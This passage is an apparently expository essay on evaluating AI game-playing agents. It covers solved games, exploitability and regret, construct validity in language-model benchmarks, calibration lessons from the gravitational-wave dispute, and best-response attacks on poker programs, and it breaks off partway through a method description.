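# Evaluating AI agents where the best play is unknown: what carries over from solved games

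## Solved games, best play and exploitability

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on games since the 1950s, partly because games have exact rules and a clear result. In a few games, the best moves are also known. For example, computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position in Connect Four, so an evaluator can mark each move of an AI agent (a program that chooses its own actions) as right or wrong, whoever the opponent is.

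Such a score measures the agent's distance from the best possible play. In most settings where people now want to test agents, the best play is unknown. Examples include running a simulated company, spending months in an online world, and playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. Evaluators there use win rates, ratings, estimates and judges, and they would like the results to mean what scores mean in Connect Four. Even a lopsided win does not show how close an agent is to perfect play. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reported that the program Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, by 15 games to one with four draws. Ataraxos is plainly the better player, but nobody can say how far it is from perfect play, because nobody has computed what perfect play is in Stratego.

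### Three ways to solve a game

A game can be "solved" in three senses, and each lets an evaluator grade different things. The common definitions come from *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994).

A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when someone has proved the result of perfect play from the starting position, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. The standard example is Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides. Hex cannot end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts its owner, so the first player would win too, which is a contradiction. The first player therefore wins with perfect play. But the proof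 does not identify any winning moves, so it does not help in grading a Hex player's moves, and on large boards nobody knows a winning strategy.

A game is *weakly solved* when there is a known strategy that secures the perfect-play result from the start against any opponent. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) did this for checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Perfect play leads to a draw, and their program never loses. The proof does not always show how to win after an opponent blunders, because proving the draw does not require it. A player could therefore draw a won position and still meet the standard for weak solving. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that Othello is also a draw with perfect play.

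In a *strongly solved* game, the best play is known from every legal position. Two people independently solved Connect Four in 1988, and *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) turned the full solution into a look-up table. The table took 47 hours to compute on one processor core and fills 89.6 GB. By starting in the centre, the first player can force a win by the 41st move of the game. With the table, an evaluator can set up any position, including those that only bad play reaches, and check whether the agent's move keeps the win. The evaluator must still choose whether to score only the result or also how quickly the agent wins. The table holds only wins, draws and losses, so a move that wins at once gets the same mark as one that wins twenty turns later, and Böck had to add a separate search to find the fastest win.

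*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines a standard between weakly and strongly solved, which requires exact answers only in positions that can arise when one side plays perfectly and the other plays anything. For Connect Four, this set is 9,074 times smaller than the full set of positions. It is large enough to grade an agent against a perfect opponent, but may not be when two fallible agents play each other, because the game can leave the set once both have made mistakes.

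Each of these solutions holds only for the exact rules that were solved. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) reports that adding "positional superko", a rule against recreating any earlier board position, changes the result of perfect play in Go on a 4 × 7 board. An evaluator who makes even a small change to a solved game therefore has to solve it again. The kind of evidence available also changes when a game is unsolved. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) checks hand-built neural networks at every position on six levels of its ladder, but offers only statistical evidence for two games on standard boards, which nobody has solved in any of the three senses.

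### Equilibrium, best response, regret and exploitability

Every position in Connect Four has at least one right move, but rock-paper-scissors and many situations in poker have none, because a predictable player loses. Best play in such games describes a whole *strategy*, a rule for choosing moves, possibly at random.

A *best response* is a strategy that scores the most against given opponents. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Regret* is the difference between the best achievable score and the score achieved, so a player who scored 3 where 5 was available has a regret of 2.

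In a *zero-sum* game one side's gain is the other's loss. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a single value, the average payoff when both sides play an equilibrium. *Exploitability* measures how far below that value a strategy can fall. Write $v_1$ for the first player's value and $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ for that player's average payoff when the two strategies are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Then, in the form that Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, uses:

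$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma_1) = v_1 - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

The second term is what $\sigma_1$ earns against an opponent who plays the best response to it. An exploitability of zero means no opponent can push the player below the value of the game.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The rules are the same for both players, so the game's value is 0. At equilibrium, each player chooses each option a third of the time.

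Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. Always playing rock would earn that opponent an average of 0, and always playing scissors −0.25. No mix of the three can earn more than the best of them, so always playing paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

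Against opponents who play scissors 60% of the time, rock 20% and paper 20%, an agent that always plays rock scores an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per game. An agent that chooses uniformly at random averages 0, as it does against any opponent.

| Strategy | Payoff against the field | Regret against the field | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter each of the others | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
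| A third each | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The payoff and exploitability columns rank the three strategies in opposite orders. Constant rock is the best possible reply to this field, but it is also the easiest of the three to exploit. The rankings differ because payoff measures how a strategy does against this field, while exploitability measures how it does against the opponent best able to beat it.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, collected 43 simple programs, or bots, from competitions of the early 2000s, and one of them plays exactly this 20/20/60 mix. Matches last 1,000 rounds. The researchers scored each bot on its average winnings against the pool and on its largest average loss to any one member. The second score approximates exploitability by giving a lower bound on it. Phasenbott won an average of 232 points per match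 and Shofar only 152, but Phasenbott lost 112 points to its worst opponent and Shofar only 17. A bot can do well on both measures. Greenberg had the highest average winnings, at 288 points, and lost fewer than 4 points to its worst opponent.

The same pool shows how much a comparative score depends on the opponents. Constant rock should win about 400 points per match from the 20/20/60 bot, but it loses 610 against the whole pool because many of the other bots detect the pattern and exploit it.

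Exploitability can fail to separate a strong agent from a weak one. Schmid points out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because both are certain to lose in the worst case. Lanctot and colleagues sensibly argue that an evaluator needs both measures.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

Exploitability works as a measure because of two properties of two-player zero-sum games, both of which follow from a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. Each player can choose the strategy with the best worst case. Under the theorem, these two worst cases are equal when measured as one player's payoff, and that number is the value of the game.

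A player who follows an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. If the rules favour neither side, or the players take turns in each seat, that player cannot lose on average. The player may earn no more than this minimum, as in rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium play only breaks even on average. In richer games, the equilibrium player usually earns more because opponents make mistakes.

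Equilibria are also interchangeable. Schmid shows that each player's equilibrium strategy maximizes that player's worst-case result, and that any two such strategies, one for each player, form an equilibrium. Two players can therefore compute different equilibria independently and still be in equilibrium when they play each other.

Both properties fail once the payoffs are *general-sum*, meaning that players can gain or lose together. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver swerves left or right. If both swerve to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and each scores 1; otherwise each scores 0. "Both left" and "both right" are both equilibria. If one driver follows the first and the other follows the second, each scores 0, so neither equilibrium strategy guarantees a score of 1 and the two are not interchangeable.

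Adding a third player causes the same problem even when the total payoff is constant. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which three players each pick a spot on a ring and want to be far from the others. In the version that *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) describes, the ring has twelve spots, numbered 1 to 12. A player's payoff is the distance to the nearest rival on one side plus the distance to the nearest rival on the other. Evenly spaced players earn 4 + 4 = 8 each, and none can do better by moving. But there are four evenly spaced arrangements, and the players may not choose the same one. Suppose one player picks 12 from the arrangement 12, 4 and 8, another picks 1 from 1, 5 and 9, and the last picks 11 from 3, 7 and 11. Each has followed an equilibrium, but the player at 12 earns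 only 1 + 1 = 2, while the other two earn 11 each.

Two players can also break the guarantee deliberately by cooperating. If they stand opposite each other, they share 18 and the third player earns the remaining 6 wherever it goes, so no strategy can protect it.

There is an algebraic reason why the yardstick itself stops working. For a pair of strategies, add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, written $b_1$ and $b_2$:

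$$[u_1(b_1,\sigma_2) - u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)] + [u_2(\sigma_1,b_2) - u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)]$$

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) calls this sum NashConv and reports half of it as the exploitability of the pair. In a zero-sum game the two subtracted terms cancel, leaving one term that depends only on $\sigma_2$ and one that depends only on $\sigma_1$. Each agent therefore has its own exploitability, which stays the same whichever opponent it plays. With general-sum payoffs the subtracted terms don't cancel, and the number describes the pair. For example, a driver who always swerves left does perfectly with one partner and badly with another, and no single number for that driver captures both results.

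Regret carries over somewhat better, since it needs only a record of what the player earned and what it could have earned. Brown and Sandholm note that the regret-reducing method that trained their poker program matches the best single fixed strategy in hindsight in any finite game. In two-player zero-sum games, but not in others, this also guarantees that the average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

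Equilibrium strategies can still do well in games with more than two players. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, built an agent that plays an exact equilibrium in a three-player game, and it beat a variety of realistic opponents. However, those matches are evidence only about the opponents tested, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game the theorem would have guaranteed a minimum result before any matches were played.

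### What might carry over

An evaluator may trust a score in a solved game and want one for a setting that nobody has solved. The absolute scale, the ranking of agents, the measuring procedure, and the interpretation of the score might each carry over. Some can carry over while others fail to, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Exploitability's absolute scale is the hardest feature to carry over to settings where best play is unknown. Zero exploitability means that a player is unbeatable, and 0.25 means that the most damaging opponent gains a quarter of a point per game. To build a similar scale there, an evaluator needs the value of best play, or at least a bound on it. A win rate also has fixed endpoints, but a player who wins every game against a weak pool might be anywhere on the absolute scale. *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning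 Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games* (Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling, 2021) raises this problem for tournaments in general, since the winner may have good strategies or the others may just have worse ones.

Agents may rank in the same order in unsolved games as in solved ones, even though nobody can say how good any of them is in the unsolved games. An evaluator can test this by running the same agents in both kinds of game and ranking them by the same measure. The measure has to stay the same because changing it can change the ranking even within a single game, as it did for the three rock-paper-scissors strategies in the table.

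Measuring procedures carry over easily from solved games because most of them can be run on any game. If one player in a two-player game commits to a strategy, finding the best response becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem, as Schmid notes, and standard training methods can be used on it. When the best play is unknown, however, the search gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If it finds an opponent who wins 0.1 per game, exploitability is at least 0.1, but a better search might have found an opponent who wins 0.25. In a solved game, an evaluator can measure exactly how far the search fell short. Assuming the same shortfall in a much larger game is a guess, though sometimes a reasonable one.

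The interpretation is what people take the score to mean about the agent, and it can be wrong even when the scale is perfect. Böck's table never makes a losing move from a winning position in Connect Four. It is fair to say that the table plays Connect Four perfectly, but not that it reasons well about strategy, because it is only an 89.6 GB file. Whether the evidence supports a claim about reasoning is a question of *construct validity*. The question is much harder to answer for a language model, which could get the same score by working out each position or by memorising the moves.

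## How a measure is validated when the true value is unknown

Suppose an evaluator tests the strategic reasoning of language models with 200 Connect Four positions and scores each model on how often it picks a best move. The evaluator can check every move against the look-up table, but nobody can observe strategic reasoning directly and compare the score with it.

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed an answer for tests of a *construct*, an attribute that people are assumed to have and that shows in their test results. Sometimes the tester can check scores against an outcome, as when an employer uses a block-stacking test to predict how well applicants will work. Without such an outcome, the tester needs a theory of the construct that predicts how scores should relate to other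 things. Cronbach and Meehl call this web of predictions a *nomological network*, and at least some of it must concern things that people can observe.

In one worked example, scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means no straight-line relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Scores should also track how tense the students seem to their friends if it measures anxiety, or the students' career aims if it measures ambition. The scores have a correlation of 0.45 with friends' ratings and a negligible correlation with career aims, so anxiety is the better interpretation.

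A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. Cronbach and Meehl also point out that a tester validates an inference from a score rather than the test itself, and that one test can support some inferences and not others. The Connect Four test is good evidence that a model can play Connect Four, but it may not be evidence that the model would bargain well.

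### Four kinds of evidence

*Content validity* is the degree to which a test's tasks cover the whole construct. Connect Four has no hidden information, chance or allies, so a test made only of Connect Four positions leaves out bluffing and bargaining. An evaluator who thinks these are part of strategic reasoning has to add games that include them.

*Convergent validity* means that scores correlate with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that work differently. If the 200 positions measure strategic reasoning, models that do well on them should also be hard to exploit in a small poker game. *Discriminant validity* means that scores correlate less with measures of other constructs. If the Connect Four score correlates as strongly with a spelling test as with poker results, the evaluator has probably measured general competence.

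Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that has a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity by definition does not include such knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a puzzle that requires some creativity suggests that at least 0.60² = 36% of the variation reflects creativity. The creative share would then be between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

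*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts a later or separate outcome that matters, such as a model's profit when it negotiates prices with strangers. A score can predict profit without measuring strategic reasoning, for instance if larger models do better at both the test and the negotiation.

Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching how people reach their answers. A similar check is easy in Connect Four, because the mirror image of a position has the mirror image of its best move. A model that works out its moves should score about the same on both versions, but one that has memorised published positions may not.

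### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Builders of language-model benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) often skip this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles to 2,189, a language model screened these down to 522, and human reviewers chose the final 445. Twenty-nine experts coded the articles on what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made for it.

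Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned concepts with disputed meanings, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, all the items came from convenience sampling, which means using whatever data are easy to get. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of its kind, which is necessary to show convergent validity.

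These percentages are approximate. Reviewers coded 46 of the articles twice, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The shortfalls are still too large for coding errors to explain. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The right-hand column applies each one to the Connect Four test.

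| Recommendation | For the Connect Four test |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State whether strategic reasoning includes bluffing and bargaining |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Check separately that the model can read the board notation |
| Make the tasks representative | Sample positions from a stated range of games and stages of play |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say which positions come from earlier tests |
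| Prepare for contamination (test items in the training data) | Keep some positions unpublished |
| Compare models statistically | Don't rank 84% above 80% on 200 positions without a test |
| Analyse the errors | See whether models miss threats or just miscount columns |
| Justify the claim of validity | Compare the scores with other measures of strategy |

The advice on representative tasks is the hardest for solved games to meet. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to be easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how it does with larger numbers. Solved games have a similar bias, because researchers could solve them only when they were small or had convenient structure, unlike Diplomacy. A test built only from solved games is therefore a convenience sample, even if its answers are exact.

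### Estimating hidden capabilities from many scores

Discriminant validity is especially hard to show for language models, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied the scores of 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The scores covered 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. A correlation of 0.6 between the Connect Four test and a poker score would therefore be weak evidence that both measure strategy, because scores for spotting sarcasm and tracking objects might correlate just as strongly.

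Psychologists often separate capabilities from scores with a latent-factor model:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one model's scores, and $f$ is a shorter list of its hidden capabilities, or factors. The table $L$ contains numbers called loadings, which show how strongly each capability affects each score, and $e$ is error specific to each test, such as an awkward answer format. If Connect Four and poker both measure strategic reasoning and spelling does not, both games should have high loadings on one factor, and spelling should have a lower loading on it.

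When Kearns fitted this model to the puzzle scores, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. It also rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a language model, so Kearns took it to be largely size in disguise. His alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, makes size an explicit influence on each capability:

$$f = w\log n + \varepsilon$$

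In this equation, $n$ is the number of parameters, $w$ is the effect of size on each capability, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that size does not explain. Kearns also rescaled the scores so they could follow an S-shaped curve from the score expected from guessing to 100%. The three largest factors in the new model accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first had its highest loadings on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third on problems that need several steps.

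Most of the change seems to come from the S-shaped curve, rather than from the explicit size term that Kearns credits with showing that the general factor is an illusion. In his own results, the rescaled scores gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) without any size term. Adding the term did improve the fit on two standard criteria that penalise extra complexity, but the fit was slightly worse on measures that do not.

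Kearns then tested whether the estimated capabilities predict scores on a new task. He hid one task at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. From the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task, he estimated how those capabilities relate to its scores, then used that relationship to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 3.561 for predictions from size alone and 1.473 for observational scaling laws, an earlier method that compresses the scores without allowing for error in individual tests.

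The structured model clearly beats size alone, but its advantage over the earlier method is doubtful. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of that difference comes from a single task about the order of events. All 19 tasks are multiple-choice puzzles, so success on them is weak evidence of how well the structured model would predict behaviour in negotiations or long games.

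### Calibrating on a known signal

Scientists can also check an instrument by feeding it a known input and seeing whether it gives the right reading. Testing a scoring method on a solved game is a similar check. A long dispute about gravitational waves, the ripples in gravity that Einstein's theory predicts, concerned how far such a check can be trusted.

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed that a large aluminium bar was detecting about seven gravitational waves a day. Six other groups looked for them and found none. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the episode in *Changing Order* (1985) and called the problem it raised the *experimenters' regress*. Physicists need a good detector to learn whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. But they can only tell that a detector is good if it gives the correct result, and they don't yet know whether the correct result is "waves"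 or "no waves".

To calibrate their detectors, Weber's critics sent electrical pulses of known strength into the bars, and they later persuaded him to do the same. Their detectors turned out to be at least as sensitive as his. Collins replied that this comparison assumes a "near identity of effect between the surrogate signal and the unknown signal", in a passage quoted by Feiten in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. An electrical pulse hits one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave would act on all of it. One researcher objected on these grounds and calibrated his own detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar. Collins argues that Weber could have rejected that too, since the pull of a nearby moving mass isn't a gravitational wave.

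On this view, calibration ended the argument because physicists agreed to stop questioning the pulse. Collins had other evidence that scientists relied on more than data. They told him that they judged rival experiments partly by the laboratory's reputation and the experimenter's personality. A member of one critical group said that an ordinary paper reporting no waves would have been ignored, so the group wrote a forceful one. But Feiten notes that scientists' use of such reasons does not show that they lacked better ones.

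Allan Franklin, who replied to Collins in 1994, treats calibration as one of several fallible checks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives his example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that splits light into its component wavelengths. If it reproduces the known spectral lines of hydrogen, physicists have more reason to trust its other readings, and if it fails, they have good reason to doubt them.

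Franklin (2010) recounts in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that the case against Weber rested on many such checks. His critics exchanged data and analysis programs. They analysed their own data with both their own method and Weber's preferred one, and still found nothing. Their method detected the calibration pulses, which his missed. A programming error of Weber's had also produced false detections, and he had once reported matching signals from two detectors whose data were taken four hours apart.

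Collins replied that Franklin had misread him. His claim, he said, was that calibration with electrical pulses need not have settled the matter, because someone could still dispute whether the pulses resembled gravitational waves. He had never argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that experiments cannot be repeated.

Collins is right that a calibration cannot by itself establish that the known signal resembles the unknown one. But physicists could test the resemblance once Weber said how the two might differ. He suggested that the bar might store energy and release it when a wave arrived, which would make it more sensitive than the usual theory allowed. Ronald Drever and his collaborators tested this for two months by sending in pulses too weak to detect without this amplification, and the bar amplified none of them. Weber later argued that real waves arrived as longer pulses than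 his critics expected, but Drever had already looked for longer pulses and found nothing.

A defender of Weber could always propose another difference, but the proposal only helps if it leads to a prediction that somebody can check. Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* describes calibration in general in a similar way, as starting from tentative assumptions that later results can force physicists to revise.

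### The similarity claim

A solved game can serve as an *anchor*, a case with a known right answer that an evaluator uses to check a measure. Like the pulse in Weber's bar, an anchor supports scores in other cases only if those cases resemble it in the respects that matter to the measure. Evaluators often leave this *similarity claim* unstated, which makes it impossible to test.

If an evaluator searches for an opponent that can exploit an agent in an unsolved game and finds none, the agent may be strong or the search may be weak. Physicists face the same problem when an experiment detects nothing. *Doing Much About Nothing* (Franklin, 2004) describes their usual remedy, which is to add an artificial signal and check whether the apparatus detects it. The evaluator could plant a flaw in a copy of the agent, such as making it surrender whenever a certain position arises, and run the search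 again. If the search misses the planted flaw, its failure to find others is little evidence that the original agent is strong.

Even if the search finds the planted flaw, the evaluator still has to assume that the agent's own flaws are no harder to find. The evaluator can test this assumption by planting subtler flaws or by running the search on older agents whose real weaknesses are now known.

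Solved games of different sizes can also show whether a measure becomes less accurate as games get larger. Suppose a search finds 95% of an agent's true exploitability in a game with a thousand positions, 90% in one with a million and 70% in one with a billion. An evaluator would then have good reason not to assume 95% in a much larger unsolved game. The trend might support a rough guess, but the guess gets less reliable the further the unsolved game's size is beyond that of the largest solved one.

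Theory can support a claim that two cases are similar when they can't be compared directly. Cronbach and Meehl note that physicists speak of the temperature of the Sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory because one theory covers both, even though the two are measured in entirely different ways. Theory similarly supports using exploitability across two-player zero-sum games, since its definition and guarantee are the same for games of every size. No such theory connects a two-player poker score to success in Diplomacy.

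An evaluator who wants to connect results in poker to results in Diplomacy needs a more specific claim than "poker is like Diplomacy," which no result could disprove. For example, the evaluator could run the same agents in both games to test whether those that are harder to exploit in poker also lose less to broken promises in Diplomacy.

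## Poker: from exact exploitability to estimates

The two-player poker games that researchers study range from 12 decision points to about 10¹⁶⁰. They are all zero-sum, so exploitability applies to each, but it is harder to compute in larger games.

Kuhn poker is the smallest of these games. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. There is at most one bet, of one chip. Leduc poker has six cards and two rounds of betting, with a shared card dealt face up between them. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) counts 12 *information sets* in Kuhn and 288 in Leduc. An information set is a decision as the player sees it, knowing their own card and the betting so far but not the opponent's card.

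Suppose a player in Kuhn poker always bets with the king, bluffs with the jack half the time and never bets with the queen. When an opponent holding the queen faces a bet, the bettor has the king two times in three. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips a third of the time and loses 2 chips the rest of the time, for an average loss of 0.67 chips, so calling is the best response. A computer can repeat this calculation at every information set, working back from the end of the game. The exact exploitability is the difference between the opponent's average winnings from these best responses and the value of the game to the opponent.

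### Abstraction, and why more detail can hurt

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares five others, with four rounds of betting. Even the *limit* version, which fixes the bet sizes, has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Programmers in the 2000s could not solve it, so they solved a smaller game, called an *abstraction*, and played its solution in the full game. An abstraction may treat similar cards as identical or allow only a few bet sizes. As computers improved, programmers solved more detailed abstractions and expected the resulting strategies to be less exploitable.

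Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested this expectation in Leduc poker, where they could compute exploitability exactly. When they solved an abstraction in which neither player could tell a private jack from a queen, the first player's strategy was exploitable for 0.54 chips per hand in the full game. When both players could tell all three cards apart, the figure rose to 0.72. Adding a bet size in a no-limit version also raised exploitability, from 0.24 chips when players could only bet everything to 0.37 when they could also bet the size of the pot.

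A small game from Waugh and colleagues shows how this can happen. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the numbers are the row player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player does best by choosing B eight times in nine, which guarantees 5.33. Without c and d, any strategy that chooses B at least five-eighths of the time solves the game, and all of these strategies guarantee at least 3.75 in the full game. If c is put back, the only solution chooses B just six times in eleven, because A does well against c. But this game still lacks d, the reply against which A does badly. In the full game this strategy guarantees only 3.27, so the more detailed game has produced a worse strategy than any solution of the smaller one.

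Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's abstraction is safe if the opponent in the solved game has every option of the full game. Programmers could rarely use this result because a game with even one unabstracted player was usually too large to solve. Since the reversals were common in Leduc, Waugh and colleagues expected them to be common in larger poker games too.

### Exact answers in limit hold'em

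Nobody could check that prediction in Texas hold'em until 2011. Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states, and a computer that examined three billion of them per second would need ten years for one best response. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this to about a day with four changes, and the answer stayed exact:

1. They organised the calculation around public information, meaning the bets and the shared cards. One set of queries to the program's strategy then serves every private hand the best responder might hold. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
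2. They sorted hands by strength at the end of the game and kept running totals, which avoids comparing every hand with every other. This step became 7.7 times faster.
3. They computed only one case where suits are interchangeable, which made the tree 21.5 times smaller.
4. They split the work into 24,570 independent parts. These take 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

Johanson and colleagues then measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Poker players measure results in *big blinds*, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and a strong professional aims to win about 5 per 100 hands. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, was exploitable for 30.0 big blinds per 100 hands. A version of Hyperborean lost to Rockhopper by 0.3 but was exploitable for 13.5, while PULPO lost to it by 0.9 and was exploitable for 39.9. The two programs had similar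 results against Rockhopper, but their exploitability differed about threefold.

The reversals that Waugh and colleagues had found in Leduc hardly appeared. With each of four methods of abstracting the cards, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies. But Johanson and colleagues found that when they kept solving the same abstraction for longer, exploitability in the full game fell at first and then slowly rose, even as the strategy got closer to perfect in the abstract game. The Leduc results disproved the general rule that larger abstractions give less exploitable strategies, but they were a poor guide to how often exceptions would occur in a larger game. An evaluator who assumes that patterns in small games will continue in larger ones could overestimate or underestimate the problems there.

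Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced, in the first version of the 2017 paper, that they had "essentially weakly solved" limit hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, is exploitable for just under 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands. To decide how close to zero was close enough, they imagined someone playing the best response for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the threshold for detecting a loss with 95% confidence is

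$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00105$$

big blinds per hand, or 0.105 per 100 hands. Cepheus is just below this. Even after a lifetime of perfect play, its opponent would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of being behind.

Bowling and colleagues also had Cepheus play older programs, to test whether results against a near-perfect opponent reveal how exploitable a program is. Hyperborean 2008 lost 2.3 big blinds per 100 hands to Cepheus and was exploitable for 26.7. Its 2009 successor lost slightly less, 1.9, but was exploitable for 44.1. Cepheus plays an approximate equilibrium and doesn't look for an opponent's weaknesses, so it takes advantage of only some of them.

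### Local best response

*No-limit* hold'em allows bets of any size up to a player's whole stack and has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for anyone to compute an exact best response. But evaluators don't need to solve the game to know its value, which is zero by symmetry if two players take turns in each seat. An attacker's average winnings are therefore still a lower bound on its victim's exploitability.

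*Local best response* is a quick way to build an attacker, which Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced. It needs access to the victim's strategy, and it works like this:

1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of cards the victim could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the victim, look up how often its strategy takes that action with each possible hand, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
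3. For each action the attacker is considering, calculate its average winnings on the assumption that the victim either folds at once or both players check and call until the end.
4. Take the action with the highest average, or fold if none is above zero.

Lisý and Bowling checked local best response on simple strategies in the full game, including one that always calls. The best response to that strategy waits for the last shared card, then bets the whole stack of 200 big blinds if its chance of winning is above half. It bets on half of all hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, so it gains 200 × ½ × (¾ − ¼) = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. When the researchers made it check and call through the first two rounds, it won 49.

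They then attacked four competition programs. Each lost at least 318 big blinds per 100 hands to the most damaging version of the attack, while a program that folds every hand loses only 75. Fewer than 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands separated the top three programs in the 2016 competition. The losses to the attack are strong evidence of a large weakness because they set a lower bound on how exploitable each program is, however crude the attacker.

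A small lower bound does not show that a program is hard to exploit. Lisý and Bowling also attacked a program that distinguished every card but modeled only a few bet sizes. When local best response was limited to those bet sizes, it lost 53.6 big blinds per 100 hands, although an exact best response with the same bets would have won 9. With more bet sizes, local best response won 240. An evaluator who had run only the first attack might have called the program unbeatable.

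### A learned best response

Local best response depends on rules of thumb about poker. Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), replaced them with a neural network and search, so that the method could work in other games:

1. Freeze the strategy of the agent under test.
2. At each decision, calculate how likely each hidden hand is, given the agent's strategy and its actions so far.
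3. Draw a hidden hand from those probabilities and simulate play from there. Search chooses the attacker's moves, and the frozen strategy chooses the agent's. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value.
4. After many simulations, choose a move according to how often the search tried each one.
5. Train the network on the results of whole games, and repeat.

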